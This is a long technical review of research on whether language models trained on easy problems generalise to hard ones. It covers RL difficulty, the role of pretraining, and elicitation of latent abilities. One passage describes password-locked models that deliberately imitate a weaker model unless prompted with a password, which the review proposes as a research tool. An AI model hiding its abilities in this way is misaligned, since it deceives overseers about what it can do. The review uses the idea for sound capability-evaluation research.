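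Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, give a fuller picture of RL on easy data. They trained models to act in five simulated environments, including an online shop and a household. They split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did on them, and then trained copies of that model on one half or the other with GRPO. These are the scores on hard tasks, with the SGR they imply:

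| Environment | Before training | After easy tasks | After hard tasks | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| ALFWorld (household) | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |

Xi and colleagues found SGR of 81% to 118% for a 3-billion-parameter instruct model, using a model-based scale of difficulty. These values are high, whereas Kordi and colleagues found weak transfer with the same kind of model and scale. However, Xi and colleagues used only two levels of difficulty, so the gap between their training and test data was smaller.

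The models also had much more to learn that applied to every task in an environment. An agent that doesn't know how a simulated shop works will fail at both easy and hard purchases, and practice on either can fix that. Training on WebShop raised the 7b model's overall score there by 58 points, but raised its scores in the other environments by less than 5 points on average. SearchQA, where performance depends more on finding and combining facts, had the smallest gains and the lowest SGR.

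In all five environments, the 3b model scored better on hard tasks after training on easy tasks and then hard ones than after training on hard tasks alone. The 7b model did so in only two.

### Why the best difficulty for RL depends on the model

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* reports that the hardest problems are the most useful for RL. Its explanation starts from how GRPO works. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, each with a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. The "advantage" of an answer is its reward minus the group's average:

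Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two out of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones is

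1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight answers, this gives:

| Success rate | Chance of a useful group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

The formula favours problems that the model solves about half the time, and treats very easy and very hard problems alike. But success rates tend to rise during training, so a problem the model solves 10% of the time becomes more useful for a while, whereas the model soon stops learning from one it solves 90% of the time.

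The experiments compared the easiest, middle and hardest tenths of GSM8K, sorted by how often the model solved each problem in five attempts. Training on the easiest tenth raised Qwen3-4B's test score by 3.5 points, and training on the hardest tenth raised it by 34.2. Only 3.7% of its training steps on easy problems had mixed results, compared with 34.1% on hard ones. Llama-3.1-8B started weaker, so fewer problems were trivial for it. Training it on the easiest tenth gave mixed results in 20.9% of steps and raised its score by 36.5 points, nearly as much as the 40.3 points from the hardest tenth.

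These gains are suspiciously large. Qwen3-14B improved by 39.4 points, so it must have started at about 60% or lower. But *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.6% on GSM8K before any finetuning. Some of the initial failures were therefore probably due to something like the length or format of the answers, not the mathematics. The GSM8K test also covers all difficulties, so the scores don't show how much training on easy problems helped on hard ones.

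Sun and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They took a model finetuned on PRM800K with SFT and trained it with RL on hard problems alone, using known answers. Its score on hard problems fell from 12.2% to 9.2%, whereas RL on easy problems raised it to 14.1%. Before RL, the model solved only 28% of the "easy" problems, so it got a mix of right and wrong answers on many of them. It probably never answered many of the hard ones correctly.

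In *VeriGate*, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct still failed every attempt at 280 GSM8K and 2,969 MATH training problems after one pass of GRPO, so these problems gave it no signal to learn from. Scoring individual steps can provide a signal, but it may reward wrong solutions. *Learning What to Learn* (2026) leaves such problems out of RL and teaches them through SFT, with solutions adjusted to be easier to follow.

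Another option, used in *Cog-DRIFT* (2026), is to rewrite hard problems as simpler variants that the model can sometimes solve. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods. This is a form of easy-to-hard transfer, but the easy versions come from the hard problems themselves, so it is weak evidence about whether training on third-grade questions helps with college chemistry.

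### How RL can amplify rare long solutions

RL can produce large gains even if it only makes some of the model's own answers more likely. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, explain this by arguing that pretraining text contains some long, careful solutions among many short answers. A model can learn to write the long solutions but rarely do so until RL makes them common.

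They tested this with small models trained from scratch to determine whether a list of 50 zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Short training examples give only the answer, while long ones also give the running result after each digit, which for 1, 0, 1, 1 would be odd, odd, even, odd. Updating a running result is simple, but working out the answer in one step is extremely hard for a neural network to learn.

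When 25% of the examples were long, the models learned to write correct long solutions about 25% of the time and guessed the rest of the time. Their overall accuracy was therefore 25% + 75%/2 = 62.5%. When the researchers always took the most likely next word, the models gave short answers and did no better than chance, even after nearly 13 million examples. A small amount of RL then raised their accuracy to 100%.

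The simplest version of RL trains the model only on its own correct answers. Let p be the share of long solutions. All of these are correct, but only half of the short guesses are, so the share of long solutions among the correct answers is

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

The share of long solutions, p, rises from 25% to 40% after one round and 57% after two. The model starts to prefer long solutions once p passes one-third. A long solution always begins with the result for the first digit, and a short guess is the same word half of the time, so after that word the model continues when p > (1 − p)/2, which simplifies to p > 1/3. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simplified linear model.

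The formula also suggests that very easy problems may be poor material for this kind of RL, because short solutions already succeed so often that training favours long ones only weakly. Each round multiplies the odds of a long solution by the success rate of long solutions divided by that of short ones. Here that ratio is 2, so long solutions go from 5% to more than half in five rounds. If short solutions were right 90% of the time, as they might be on easy arithmetic, the ratio would be only 1.11 and the same change would take 28 rounds.

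RL can't amplify what the model hasn't learned at all. In a similar experiment on multiplying seven-digit numbers, only 10% of the solutions in the first-stage training data were long. The model never learned the long method in that stage, and RL failed. With five-digit numbers and 25% long solutions, RL took the model from almost no correct answers to nearly all correct, at least when the researchers always chose the most likely next word.

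Tsilivis and colleagues found a similar pattern when they finetuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K with reasoning in only 5% of the examples. RL quickly raised the model's accuracy to that of a model finetuned with reasoning in every example. The model then kept improving, and its solutions were unlike those in the finetuning data. The researchers think these solutions came from pretraining.

In all of these experiments, the RL problems were as hard as the test problems. The account would explain easy-to-hard transfer only if a habit of careful reasoning rewarded on easy problems carried over to hard ones. That is plausible, but these experiments don't test it.

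### Does RL transfer further, or does it just get better data?

RL normally trains a model on many solutions to each problem, while SFT often uses only one. Hou and colleagues tested whether this explains why RL tends to generalise better. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and measured its average score on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem scored lower than RL. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as the model had produced during RL, SFT almost matched RL. It fully matched RL when they added about 98,000 incorrect solutions, which brought the total to the number of attempts made during RL.

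SFT did even better than RL when 90% of the solutions came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger one. This doesn't make RL unnecessary, since getting most of those solutions required running RL first. The experiment also measures transfer to other subjects, not to harder problems. Still, it suggests that studies of easy-to-hard generalisation that use SFT with a single solution per question may underestimate what SFT can do.

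The difficulty of the data could also explain some of RL's advantage. GRPO largely ignores problems that the model always or never solves, whereas SFT learns from all of them. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) similarly filters SFT data by difficulty for models that handle both images and text. SFT on the filtered data did better than RL on unfamiliar kinds of data.

Hou and colleagues think more solutions help because they include rarer methods. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) supports this with a test that does go beyond the training difficulty, using generated problems with SFT on difficulties 1 to 5, RL up to 10 and tests up to 15. One copy of OLMo3-7B trained on varied solutions during SFT and another on similar ones, then both went through the same RL. The first copy solved more problems in every difficulty band, including those above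 10. Across the test, it solved 1,133 problems that the second missed, and missed only 53 that the second solved. Since the RL was the same, the variety of the solutions to the easy problems must have made the difference.

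## Is pretraining the cause of the wider transfer?

Hase and colleagues credit pretraining for the contrast between their results and the failures of older networks. Their experiments can't test this, because they used only pretrained models, as did most of the other finetuning studies described so far. The older networks that Lake and Baroni trained were also far smaller than Llama-2-70b, had a different design and learned a different task, and any of these differences could explain the contrast.

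Experiments that isolate the effect of pretraining find that it helps models solve harder problems, often substantially. But these experiments use generated tasks such as long additions and mazes, and some networks solve problems much harder than those they were trained on without any pretraining.

### Two ways to isolate pretraining

One design compares two copies of the same network, one starting from pretrained weights and the other from random weights. Researchers finetune both on the same easy problems and then test them on harder ones.

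The other design uses checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights that its developer saved during pretraining. If pretraining causes the transfer, later checkpoints should solve harder problems after the same finetuning. Researchers can also vary the content of pretraining, as Zhang, Neubig and Yue did with generated problems, but this requires pretraining a new model for each mixture.

Comparing pretrained and random weights wouldn't work for the third-grade-to-college test. A network with random weights can't read, and 160 questions are too few to teach it. It would score about 25% on the college questions without finetuning, after finetuning on third-grade questions and after finetuning on college questions, so SGR would be undefined (0/0). The comparison would only show that a model has to know some language before it can answer questions.

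A useful comparison needs a task that both copies can learn at the easy level, so that any difference appears at the harder levels. The experiments therefore use generated problems, which means their results apply only indirectly to college chemistry.

### Following a chain of plus and minus signs

An early comparison of this kind comes from Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*. They trained pretrained and randomly initialised copies of BERT on puzzles such as

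b = −a; d = −c; c = +b; a = +1

The task is to find the value of every letter. Starting from a = 1, the chain gives b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1. The puzzles in the experiment had 12 statements in random order. During training, the networks were shown the correct values for only the first six letters in the chain, and the test covered all 12. Every puzzle had the same length, so unfamiliar input lengths can't explain failures on the later letters.

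The randomly initialised BERT learned the first six letters, did slightly better than chance on the seventh and failed on the rest. The pretrained BERT did much better on the later letters and needed far fewer passes through the data.

The pretrained BERT did just as well when Zhang and colleagues replaced "=" and "−" with arbitrary symbols, so its wider transfer probably didn't come from learning what those signs mean during pretraining.

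They then looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer like BERT that move information between positions in the text. In the pretrained BERT, some heads linked each symbol to its other occurrences, which is useful for getting from "b = −a" to "a = +1". Other heads linked neighbouring symbols, which helps to carry a value from one side of a statement to the other.

To test whether these two patterns explained the advantage, the researchers trained a randomly initialised BERT on random data rather than text until its attention matched the patterns, then trained it on the puzzles. It did far better on the later letters than an ordinary randomly initialised BERT. A figure caption in the paper says this closed the gap with pretrained BERT, but the main text makes the safer claim that the patterns account for "much of the advantage".

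Pretraining seems to have helped with these puzzles mainly by giving the network a structure for finding earlier occurrences of a symbol, which is useful in almost any text. The puzzles require no facts, so the experiment could not have shown that knowledge matters. Transfer from third-grade to college questions may depend much more on knowledge.

Pretraining may also keep a network from learning a shortcut. The value of the last letter depends only on whether the number of minus signs is even or odd, so a network can find it without following the chain. In the example, two minus signs give d = 1. When the researchers trained randomly initialised networks on all 12 values, the networks learned the last letter before almost all the others. Training on the first five letters and the last one made performance on the letters in between much worse. The researchers suggest preventing this by pretraining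 the network or building in the attention patterns.

Changing the network's design also helped. ALBERT, a variant of BERT that applies the same layer repeatedly, started from random weights and was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth letters, with some success on the ninth. It may not have needed pretraining because its design suits a task that repeats the same step.

### Learning long problems from a related task

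If pretraining helps by supplying reusable parts, training on a related task should help too. *Extrapolation by Association* tests this with small transformers trained from scratch. The main task is to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first, so 58 + 67 = 125 becomes 85 + 76 = 521. Transformers trained on this task alone failed on longer numbers.

The researchers then added two related tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits: adding each pair of digits while ignoring the carries, and marking where the carries occur. Some of the networks could then do full additions of up to about 32 digits, although they had trained on full additions of only up to 16 digits.

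The same approach worked for strings and mazes. For instance, networks learned to reverse long strings and, as a separate task, to switch upper and lower case in long strings. These networks could do both at once on longer strings than they had practised the combined task on.

When the additional task was to copy the first of two long numbers, the networks still couldn't add longer numbers, so long inputs alone were not enough. Related tasks did help, but accuracy on addition stayed low beyond 32 digits, the length of the longest numbers in any of the tasks. If pretraining works in the same way, it will help with hard problems only where the corpus contains related material that is about as hard.

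The researchers also looked for shared attention heads. They disabled each of a network's 36 heads in turn, by replacing its output with an average, and measured how much accuracy fell on each task. As the related tasks came to depend on the same heads, the difference between their ranges generally shrank. This didn't happen with the copying task. This correlation is weaker evidence than the LEGO study, which built the patterns in and then measured the effect.

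The results also varied a lot across the five runs of each experiment, which used the same data but different random starting weights, and not every run extended the range. Even within a run, accuracy on additions of 17 to 32 digits kept rising and falling while accuracy on shorter ones stayed high. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) found similar instability. Its networks could add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training, but success depended heavily on the starting weights and the order of the data. A single run from each starting point is therefore weak evidence unless the difference is very large.

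### Later checkpoints handle longer problems

*Extrapolation by Association* also applies the checkpoint design to SmolLM-360M, a small open model pretrained on text and code. The researchers finetuned checkpoints from 160,000 to 2.56 million pretraining steps on short reversed additions and small mazes, then tested them on longer additions and larger mazes. On both tasks, generalisation improved steadily with more pretraining.

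The model could hardly do either task before finetuning. It got almost no reversed additions right when prompted, and the symbols for places in the maze were new to it. The maze result is more surprising, because the pretraining text probably included plenty of ordinary addition.

The researchers suggest that pretraining acts like the related tasks in their other experiments. This is plausible, but they didn't identify which text helped or check whether mazes and text depend on the same heads. They also had no copy of SmolLM-360M with random weights, so the trend only covers improvement after the first 160,000 steps of pretraining. Some of that improvement could come from later checkpoints learning the short problems more thoroughly.

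### How deep can training push a model?

Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) used both designs on a single task in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*. The model has to name the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning. The proofs use invented words such as "zorbi", so factual knowledge doesn't help. The difficulty of a problem is its lookahead, the number of steps ahead the model has to search.

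Training began at lookahead 1. The limit rose by one whenever the model got 98% of its latest 800 training examples right. The table shows the highest lookahead each model completed, with compute in petaFLOPs (10¹⁵ arithmetic operations):

| Model | Finetuning compute | From pretrained weights | From random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 300,000 | 46 | 13 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.5 million | 63 | 23 |
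| Qwen3-0.6B | 300,000 | 145 | 16 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5 million | 244 | 35 |

To match the random-weight copies' final results in the table, pretrained Pythia needed about 53 times less compute and pretrained Qwen about 117 times less. Each result comes from one run, but the differences are much too large to dismiss for that reason.

The copies differed in more than their starting weights. Copies with random starting weights barely improved with the small updates that suit finetuning, so Huang and colleagues chose the update size and the number of examples per update separately for each copy. This is fairer than using settings that suit only one. A bigger problem is that the pretrained Qwen model had also been through its developer's later training stages, which may account for some of its lead. Pythia is a base model, so it gives a cleaner comparison.

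The researchers also estimated how far each model could get with unlimited compute. They fitted the curve

L = L_max × (1 − exp(−(C/C₀)ᵏ))

where L is the lookahead completed and C is the compute used. The fit chooses C₀ and k, which set the curve's scale and shape, and L_max, the ceiling that the curve approaches. For Qwen3-0.6B, the ceiling was about 324 from pretrained weights and 120 from random ones.

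These ceilings are less certain than the results in the table, because neither copy had reached its estimated ceiling even after further training. The random-weight copy had reached lookahead 61, about half its ceiling, and the pretrained copy had reached 244, about three-quarters of its ceiling. The evidence that pretraining speeds up progress is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raises the ceiling.

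More importantly, this experiment doesn't measure easy-to-hard generalisation, because a lookahead counted as completed only after the models had trained on it. Pythia's result of 63 means it could learn problems with a lookahead of 63, not that it could solve them after training only on easier ones.

Easy problems were still useful as preparation for harder ones. Qwen3-0.6B got stuck at about 45% accuracy when it trained on lookaheads of up to 256 from the start, but reached 98% when the limit rose in steps of eight. This matches the role that Bengio and colleagues gave easy examples in curriculum learning.

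### Counting the cost of pretraining

Comparing models at equal finetuning compute leaves out the compute used for pretraining. A fairer comparison would also give the random-weight copy that compute, to use for training on the task.

The Pythia checkpoints make a rough version of this possible. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. For 1.4 billion weights and 210 billion tokens, that comes to about 1.76 million petaFLOPs, more than the largest finetuning budget in the table. Adding the cost of pretraining to the finetuning compute needed to complete lookahead 24 gives these totals, in thousands of petaFLOPs:

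| Pretraining tokens | Pretraining compute | Finetuning compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,640 | 1,640 |
| 2.1 billion | 18 | 259 | 277 |
| 21 billion | 176 | 203 | 379 |
| 210 billion | 1,764 | 28 | 1,792 |

A small amount of pretraining greatly reduced the total compute needed. Including pretraining, the checkpoint with 2.1 billion tokens needed only about a sixth as much as the copy that started from random weights. Extra compute therefore can't explain the whole advantage of pretraining, since the random-weight copy used far more, all of it on the task.

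At this lookahead, pretraining on 210 billion tokens used slightly more compute than it saved. At lookahead 32, the total including pretraining was about 1.8 million petaFLOPs, compared with 4.4 million when training from random weights. Developers can also reuse a pretrained model for many tasks, which spreads the pretraining compute across them.

But more pretraining didn't always take the model further. With 500,000 petaFLOPs of finetuning, the checkpoints pretrained on 2.1 billion and 21 billion tokens both stopped at lookahead 27, while the one pretrained on 210 billion reached 57. The 21-billion-token checkpoint improved faster than the 2.1-billion-token one at first, but the advantage disappeared. Three checkpoints are too few to show whether the improvement between 21 billion and 210 billion tokens was gradual or sudden.

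### Reaching harder problems without their answers

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing easy-to-hard generalisation, because its models never get the correct answers to the harder problems. Lee and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on additions of up to 16 digits, with the digits written in reverse order. The network then answered 17-digit problems, trained on its own answers, and moved on to 18 digits. By repeating this, it reached nearly perfect accuracy on 100-digit additions.

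The method works because a network can often solve problems slightly harder than the ones it was trained on. It is less reliable when mistakes build up from round to round. For multiplication and mazes, Lee and colleagues had to filter the answers, for example by keeping only the ones several networks agreed on.

Pretrained Llama models progressed faster than the network trained from scratch on several tasks. But the Llama models had 1 billion and 3 billion weights, while the other network had 14 million, so size could explain the difference. The result from scratch does show that a network can go far beyond the difficulty of its labelled data without pretraining, at least on a simple task with gradual steps.

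### Where pretraining doesn't help

Pretraining does not guarantee transfer either. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* that ordinary finetuning on short problems led to poor results on longer ones, regardless of model size. Pretrained models did much better when the prompt contained worked examples and the models wrote out their steps before answering. The benefit of pretraining may therefore depend on whether the model writes out its reasoning.

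*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) examines whether pretraining removes limits that theory predicts for transformers. One task is to find a given symbol in a string and name the symbol next to it. In the string "k 4 m 7 k 2", for example, the symbol after the first k is 4 and the symbol after the last k is 2. According to the theory, transformers can learn the first-occurrence version in a way that works on longer strings, but not the last-occurrence version. The prediction is the same whether the task asks for the symbol before or after the given one.

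Pretrained Llama and Qwen models didn't follow this pattern when they learned the tasks from examples in the prompt. They were consistently better at naming the symbol after the given one than the symbol before it, probably because predicting text gives more practice at naming what comes next. They also did poorly on the first-occurrence version, even though it should be learnable. Pretraining had evidently strengthened some abilities much more than others.

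Theory predicts that transformers will have trouble copying longer strings that contain repeated symbols. The pretrained models copied strings of up to 50 symbols nearly perfectly, but they made mistakes on passages of meaningless Latin about 500 tokens long. Most of these mistakes came where the theory predicts difficulty, after words that were followed by different words elsewhere in the passage.

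Veitsman and colleagues conclude that pretraining strengthens some abilities without removing the underlying limits on length. Finetuning removed the difference between naming the preceding symbol and naming the following one, but only on tasks where models can in theory generalise to longer inputs. SmolLM-360M's gains on addition and mazes may therefore not appear on every task.

### Does transfer improve steadily during pretraining?

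The steady improvement of SmolLM-360M seems to conflict with a study of larger models. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested many checkpoints of Olmo 3 and of Apertus, another open family, on questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one test, the prompt contains these examples:

- 8 − 7 = 1
- 1 + 1 = 2
- 192 − 189 = 3

The model then has to calculate 68 − 60. The right answer is 8, but a model that continues the sequence of answers will output 4. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests stayed stable throughout.

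One more training step made almost no difference, so single updates didn't cause the swings. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced them but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues think that general methods and superficial patterns compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the latest pretraining data may determine which prevails. In a small experiment, they continued pretraining on data chosen to favour calculation over extending the sequence, which made the model's behaviour more stable.

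They also tested whether the swings affect finetuning. They finetuned two checkpoints on mathematics, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that had done well on their tests and one from 4.9 trillion that had done badly. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, and the later one scored 29.8%. The earlier checkpoint also beat the final ones, even though further pretraining improved performance on mathematics itself.

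This test is more realistic than addition and mazes, but it changes the subject matter as well as the difficulty. The main version of GPQA also has only 448 questions, so a difference of 6.5 points could partly be chance.

The length of finetuning also complicates the comparison. Ren and colleagues found that training on long mathematics solutions first lowered scores in other subjects and then raised them again over eight passes through the data, so transfer looked weak after a single pass. If two checkpoints recover at different speeds, which one scores higher may depend on when finetuning stops. Wen and colleagues also trained for several passes, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

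The swings can be reconciled with SmolLM-360M's steady trend, since widely spaced checkpoints can show a general improvement and miss short reversals. The Olmo 3 model's score collapsed and recovered within 40 billion tokens, while the SmolLM-360M checkpoints covered a sixteenfold range of pretraining steps. Wen and colleagues also found that models tended to choose the right answer more often with more pretraining, despite the swings.

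The tests also differ. The sequence of answers in the prompt pushes the model towards the wrong method, whereas finetuning on additions rewards the right one, so a checkpoint that fails the first test may still have learned something useful for the second. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because Wen and colleagues found similar swings when they finetuned checkpoints. In one case, they trained the model on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function and then asked it to describe the function.

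So pretraining may improve transfer on average without improving it at every step. Finetuning many closely spaced checkpoints on the same additions would show whether the steady trend includes similar swings.

### Is it the data or the training method?

In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately varied the pretraining data, the network design and the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights). They measured each model's loss on many pieces of text it wasn't trained on. Loss is higher when the model predicts text less well.

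Changing the optimiser shifted the loss by nearly the same amount on easy and hard text. The difference between two common optimisers, Adam and Muon, was about 0.07 on both. Moderate changes to the network's design also shifted the loss nearly uniformly, but making the network very narrow did not.

By contrast, models trained on scientific papers or computer code did relatively well on different passages from a model trained on web text, even with the same optimiser and design. This suggests that the data largely determine what is easy or hard for a model, while the optimiser mostly affects how well it does overall. This fits the finding in *Extrapolation by Association* that only related tasks extend a network's range.

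However, a network's design can affect how well it solves harder problems more than how well it predicts similar text. When the researchers removed the part of the network that represents word order, the pattern of losses (which text was easy or hard to predict) stayed nearly the same. In *Extrapolation by Association*, removing the same part made transfer to longer problems much weaker on most tasks. Two models can therefore have similar patterns of losses and still differ in how far they generalise.

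## Does easy data bring out abilities the model already has?

Hase and colleagues think Llama-2-70b had picked up college science during pretraining, and that finetuning on third-grade questions only got it to use what it already knew. If this elicitation explanation is right, the difficulty of the finetuning data should hardly matter.

A simple calculation shows how easy examples could bring out an ability the model already has. A base model has seen exam questions followed by good answers, bad answers and further questions, so it can continue a question in several ways. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance of answering as well as it can and a 99% chance of picking one of four options at random. On easy questions, it gives the right option a probability of 90% when it answers as well as it can and 25% when it guesses. Each solved easy question in the prompt then multiplies the odds that it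 answers as well as it can, rather than guessing, by 0.90/0.25 = 3.6. After four examples, it is more likely to answer as well as it can than to guess, and after ten the odds are about 3,700 to 1.

Hard examples would also show the model that the task is to answer correctly, but more slowly. If the model gives the right option on hard questions a probability of only 40%, each example multiplies the odds by 1.6, and it takes ten examples to bring them above even. Easy examples work better here because the model recognises more easily that their answers are correct. How well it then does on a hard test question depends on what it learned in pretraining.

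The numbers are invented, and real models don't choose between just two behaviours. But the explanation does lead to four predictions:

- A few examples should give most of the gain.
- Finetuning should need to change very little in the model's weights.
- Correct labels should add little to what the model can work out for itself.
- Models that already know how to answer questions should gain less.

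### How little training is enough?

Hase and colleagues used only eight or ten examples in their prompts because longer prompts brought diminishing returns. The answer to a four-option question carries at most 2 bits of information, so the answers in a ten-question prompt carry at most 20 bits. That is too little to convey college chemistry, and the text of third-grade questions doesn't contain it either.

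*Bits That Count* quantifies this argument using "excess description length", the number of bits of generalisable information a model takes in during finetuning. When the model already has an ability, a single example can sometimes bring out much of its best performance. Teaching it a new ability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. The paper's controlled experiments link this difference to whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand.

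*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained only a small number of randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully finetuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The relationship between the number of weights trained and the share of the gap closed held across several kinds of task, model sizes and model families.

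At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 200 bytes, about as much as a long sentence, which is too little to store a new school subject. But 10,000 weights hold 20,000 bytes, or more than 3,000 words of plain text, so some of the second half of the gap could come from new learning.

These comparisons vary the amount of training, not the difficulty of the data. A more direct test could use the models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, which imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers know these models have the hidden ability, so they could finetune one on easy problems without the password and measure how much of its ability on hard problems comes back.

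### Do the examples only show the answer format?

The examples might only show the model how to reply, for instance by choosing one of the listed options, which would be the least interesting kind of elicitation. Hase and colleagues tested this with trivially simple questions, such as which of cheese, an apple, a carrot and bread is usually yellow, or whether cheese comes from a plant. ChatGPT wrote 50 multiple-choice questions to match the format of MMLU and 40 yes/no questions to match StrategyQA. The researchers put ten or eight of these questions in each prompt, averaged the results over five prompts, and compared them with the results from real easy and hard examples.

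Hase and colleagues conclude that the format alone is not enough, because some kinds of prompt worked better than others. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the best kind of prompt beat the others by a statistically significant margin. On StrategyQA, without written-out reasoning, hard examples gave Llama-2-70b no benefit.

This conclusion is reasonable but modest. The control can show that the format doesn't explain the whole gain, but the format could still explain most of it. Comparing the best-performing kind of prompt with the rest also makes a statistically significant difference more likely to arise by chance. Questions about cheese and washing-up differ from exam questions in topic as well as difficulty.

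The result is also slight evidence against the elicitation explanation. If examples only have to signal that the model should answer correctly, a question about yellow food should work as well as any other. Hase and colleagues say that performance varied with the difficulty of the examples, which is evidence against a pure format effect but also against their claim that elicitation is largely independent of difficulty.

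Random labels give a better estimate of how much the format contributes, because they show the format and topic but not which answers are right. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on a version of GSM8K in which the model judges whether a given solution is correct. Four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points, to 61%. Sixteen examples with correct labels raised it to about 68%, so roughly three-fifths of the gain didn't depend on the labels being right.

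The share varied a lot between tasks. On Alpaca, where the model chooses the more helpful and harmless of two replies, one example with a random label scored within a point of correct labels. When the task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written, examples with random labels did worse than no examples.

### Can a model supply its own labels?

If pretraining has already taught a model what a correct answer is, the model should be able to label its own training data. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another.

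Suppose the data contains several proposed solutions to word problems, and the model has to label each one true or false. To score a set of labels, ICM hides each label in turn and asks how probable the model finds it given all the others. If the labels mark correct solutions as true, the model can recognise the pattern and predict the hidden label confidently. If they are haphazard, it can't. The full score is

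U = α × P − I

where P is the sum of the log probabilities of the labels, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. Two solutions with different final answers can't both be true, for example. Without this second term, the search could get a high score by giving every solution the same label.

The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score goes up. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

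Wen and colleagues then finetuned base models from the Llama 3 family on the resulting labels. These are the test accuracies:

| Task | Finetuned on supplied labels | Finetuned on the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 92.0 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca: which reply is better? | 65.5 | 68.0 |

The supplied labels were correct for the first two tasks. For Alpaca, one human annotator labelled each example, and the test used the majority opinion of four. On the blog-post task, the model was 79.7% accurate when the examples in its prompt had its own labels and 80.5% accurate when they had correct ones. Human annotators got about 60% right, so the model had an ability that they could not have taught it.

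Wen and colleagues found that finetuning on the model's own labels worked much better than finetuning on correct labels with random errors added until they were equally inaccurate. A general tolerance for wrong labels therefore probably doesn't fully explain why the model's own labels work. The researchers suspect that these labels work better because they fit the model's understanding of the task.

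ICM did no better than guessing when the researchers made up a preference for poems containing the word "sun". The model had no basis for connecting that word with good poetry. Labels are still necessary when pretraining hasn't made the desired behaviour prominent.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of where the missing supervision comes from. The pretrained model serves as a prior, an initial estimate of which labels are plausible. Pretraining used a huge amount of text, so the whole process does use outside data, even though the last stage has no labels.

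### Where correct labels still help

Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with simpler ways of producing labels. One used the model's predictions from one round as the examples in the next round's prompt. With fewer than 3,000 training examples, such methods came close to correct labels on GSM8K and Alpaca.

When the researchers used the full training sets, which are more than ten times larger, correct labels gave about 10 points more than with the small sets. Self-labelling usually gained nothing, and some versions fell to between 50% and 55%. The prediction that labels add little therefore seems to hold only for small training sets. A large set of correct labels may teach the model something new, or correct mistakes that the model would otherwise repeat in its own labels. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM itself at this size.

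They also found problems with the original experiments. The prompts ended in a stray space, which makes Llama models more likely to continue with a number than a word. Removing the space improved the scores without training, so some of the apparent gain from ICM probably came from compensating for a poor prompt. On TruthfulQA, the consistency check used information about which answers shared the same correct label, so one obviously false answer could reveal the labels of the others.

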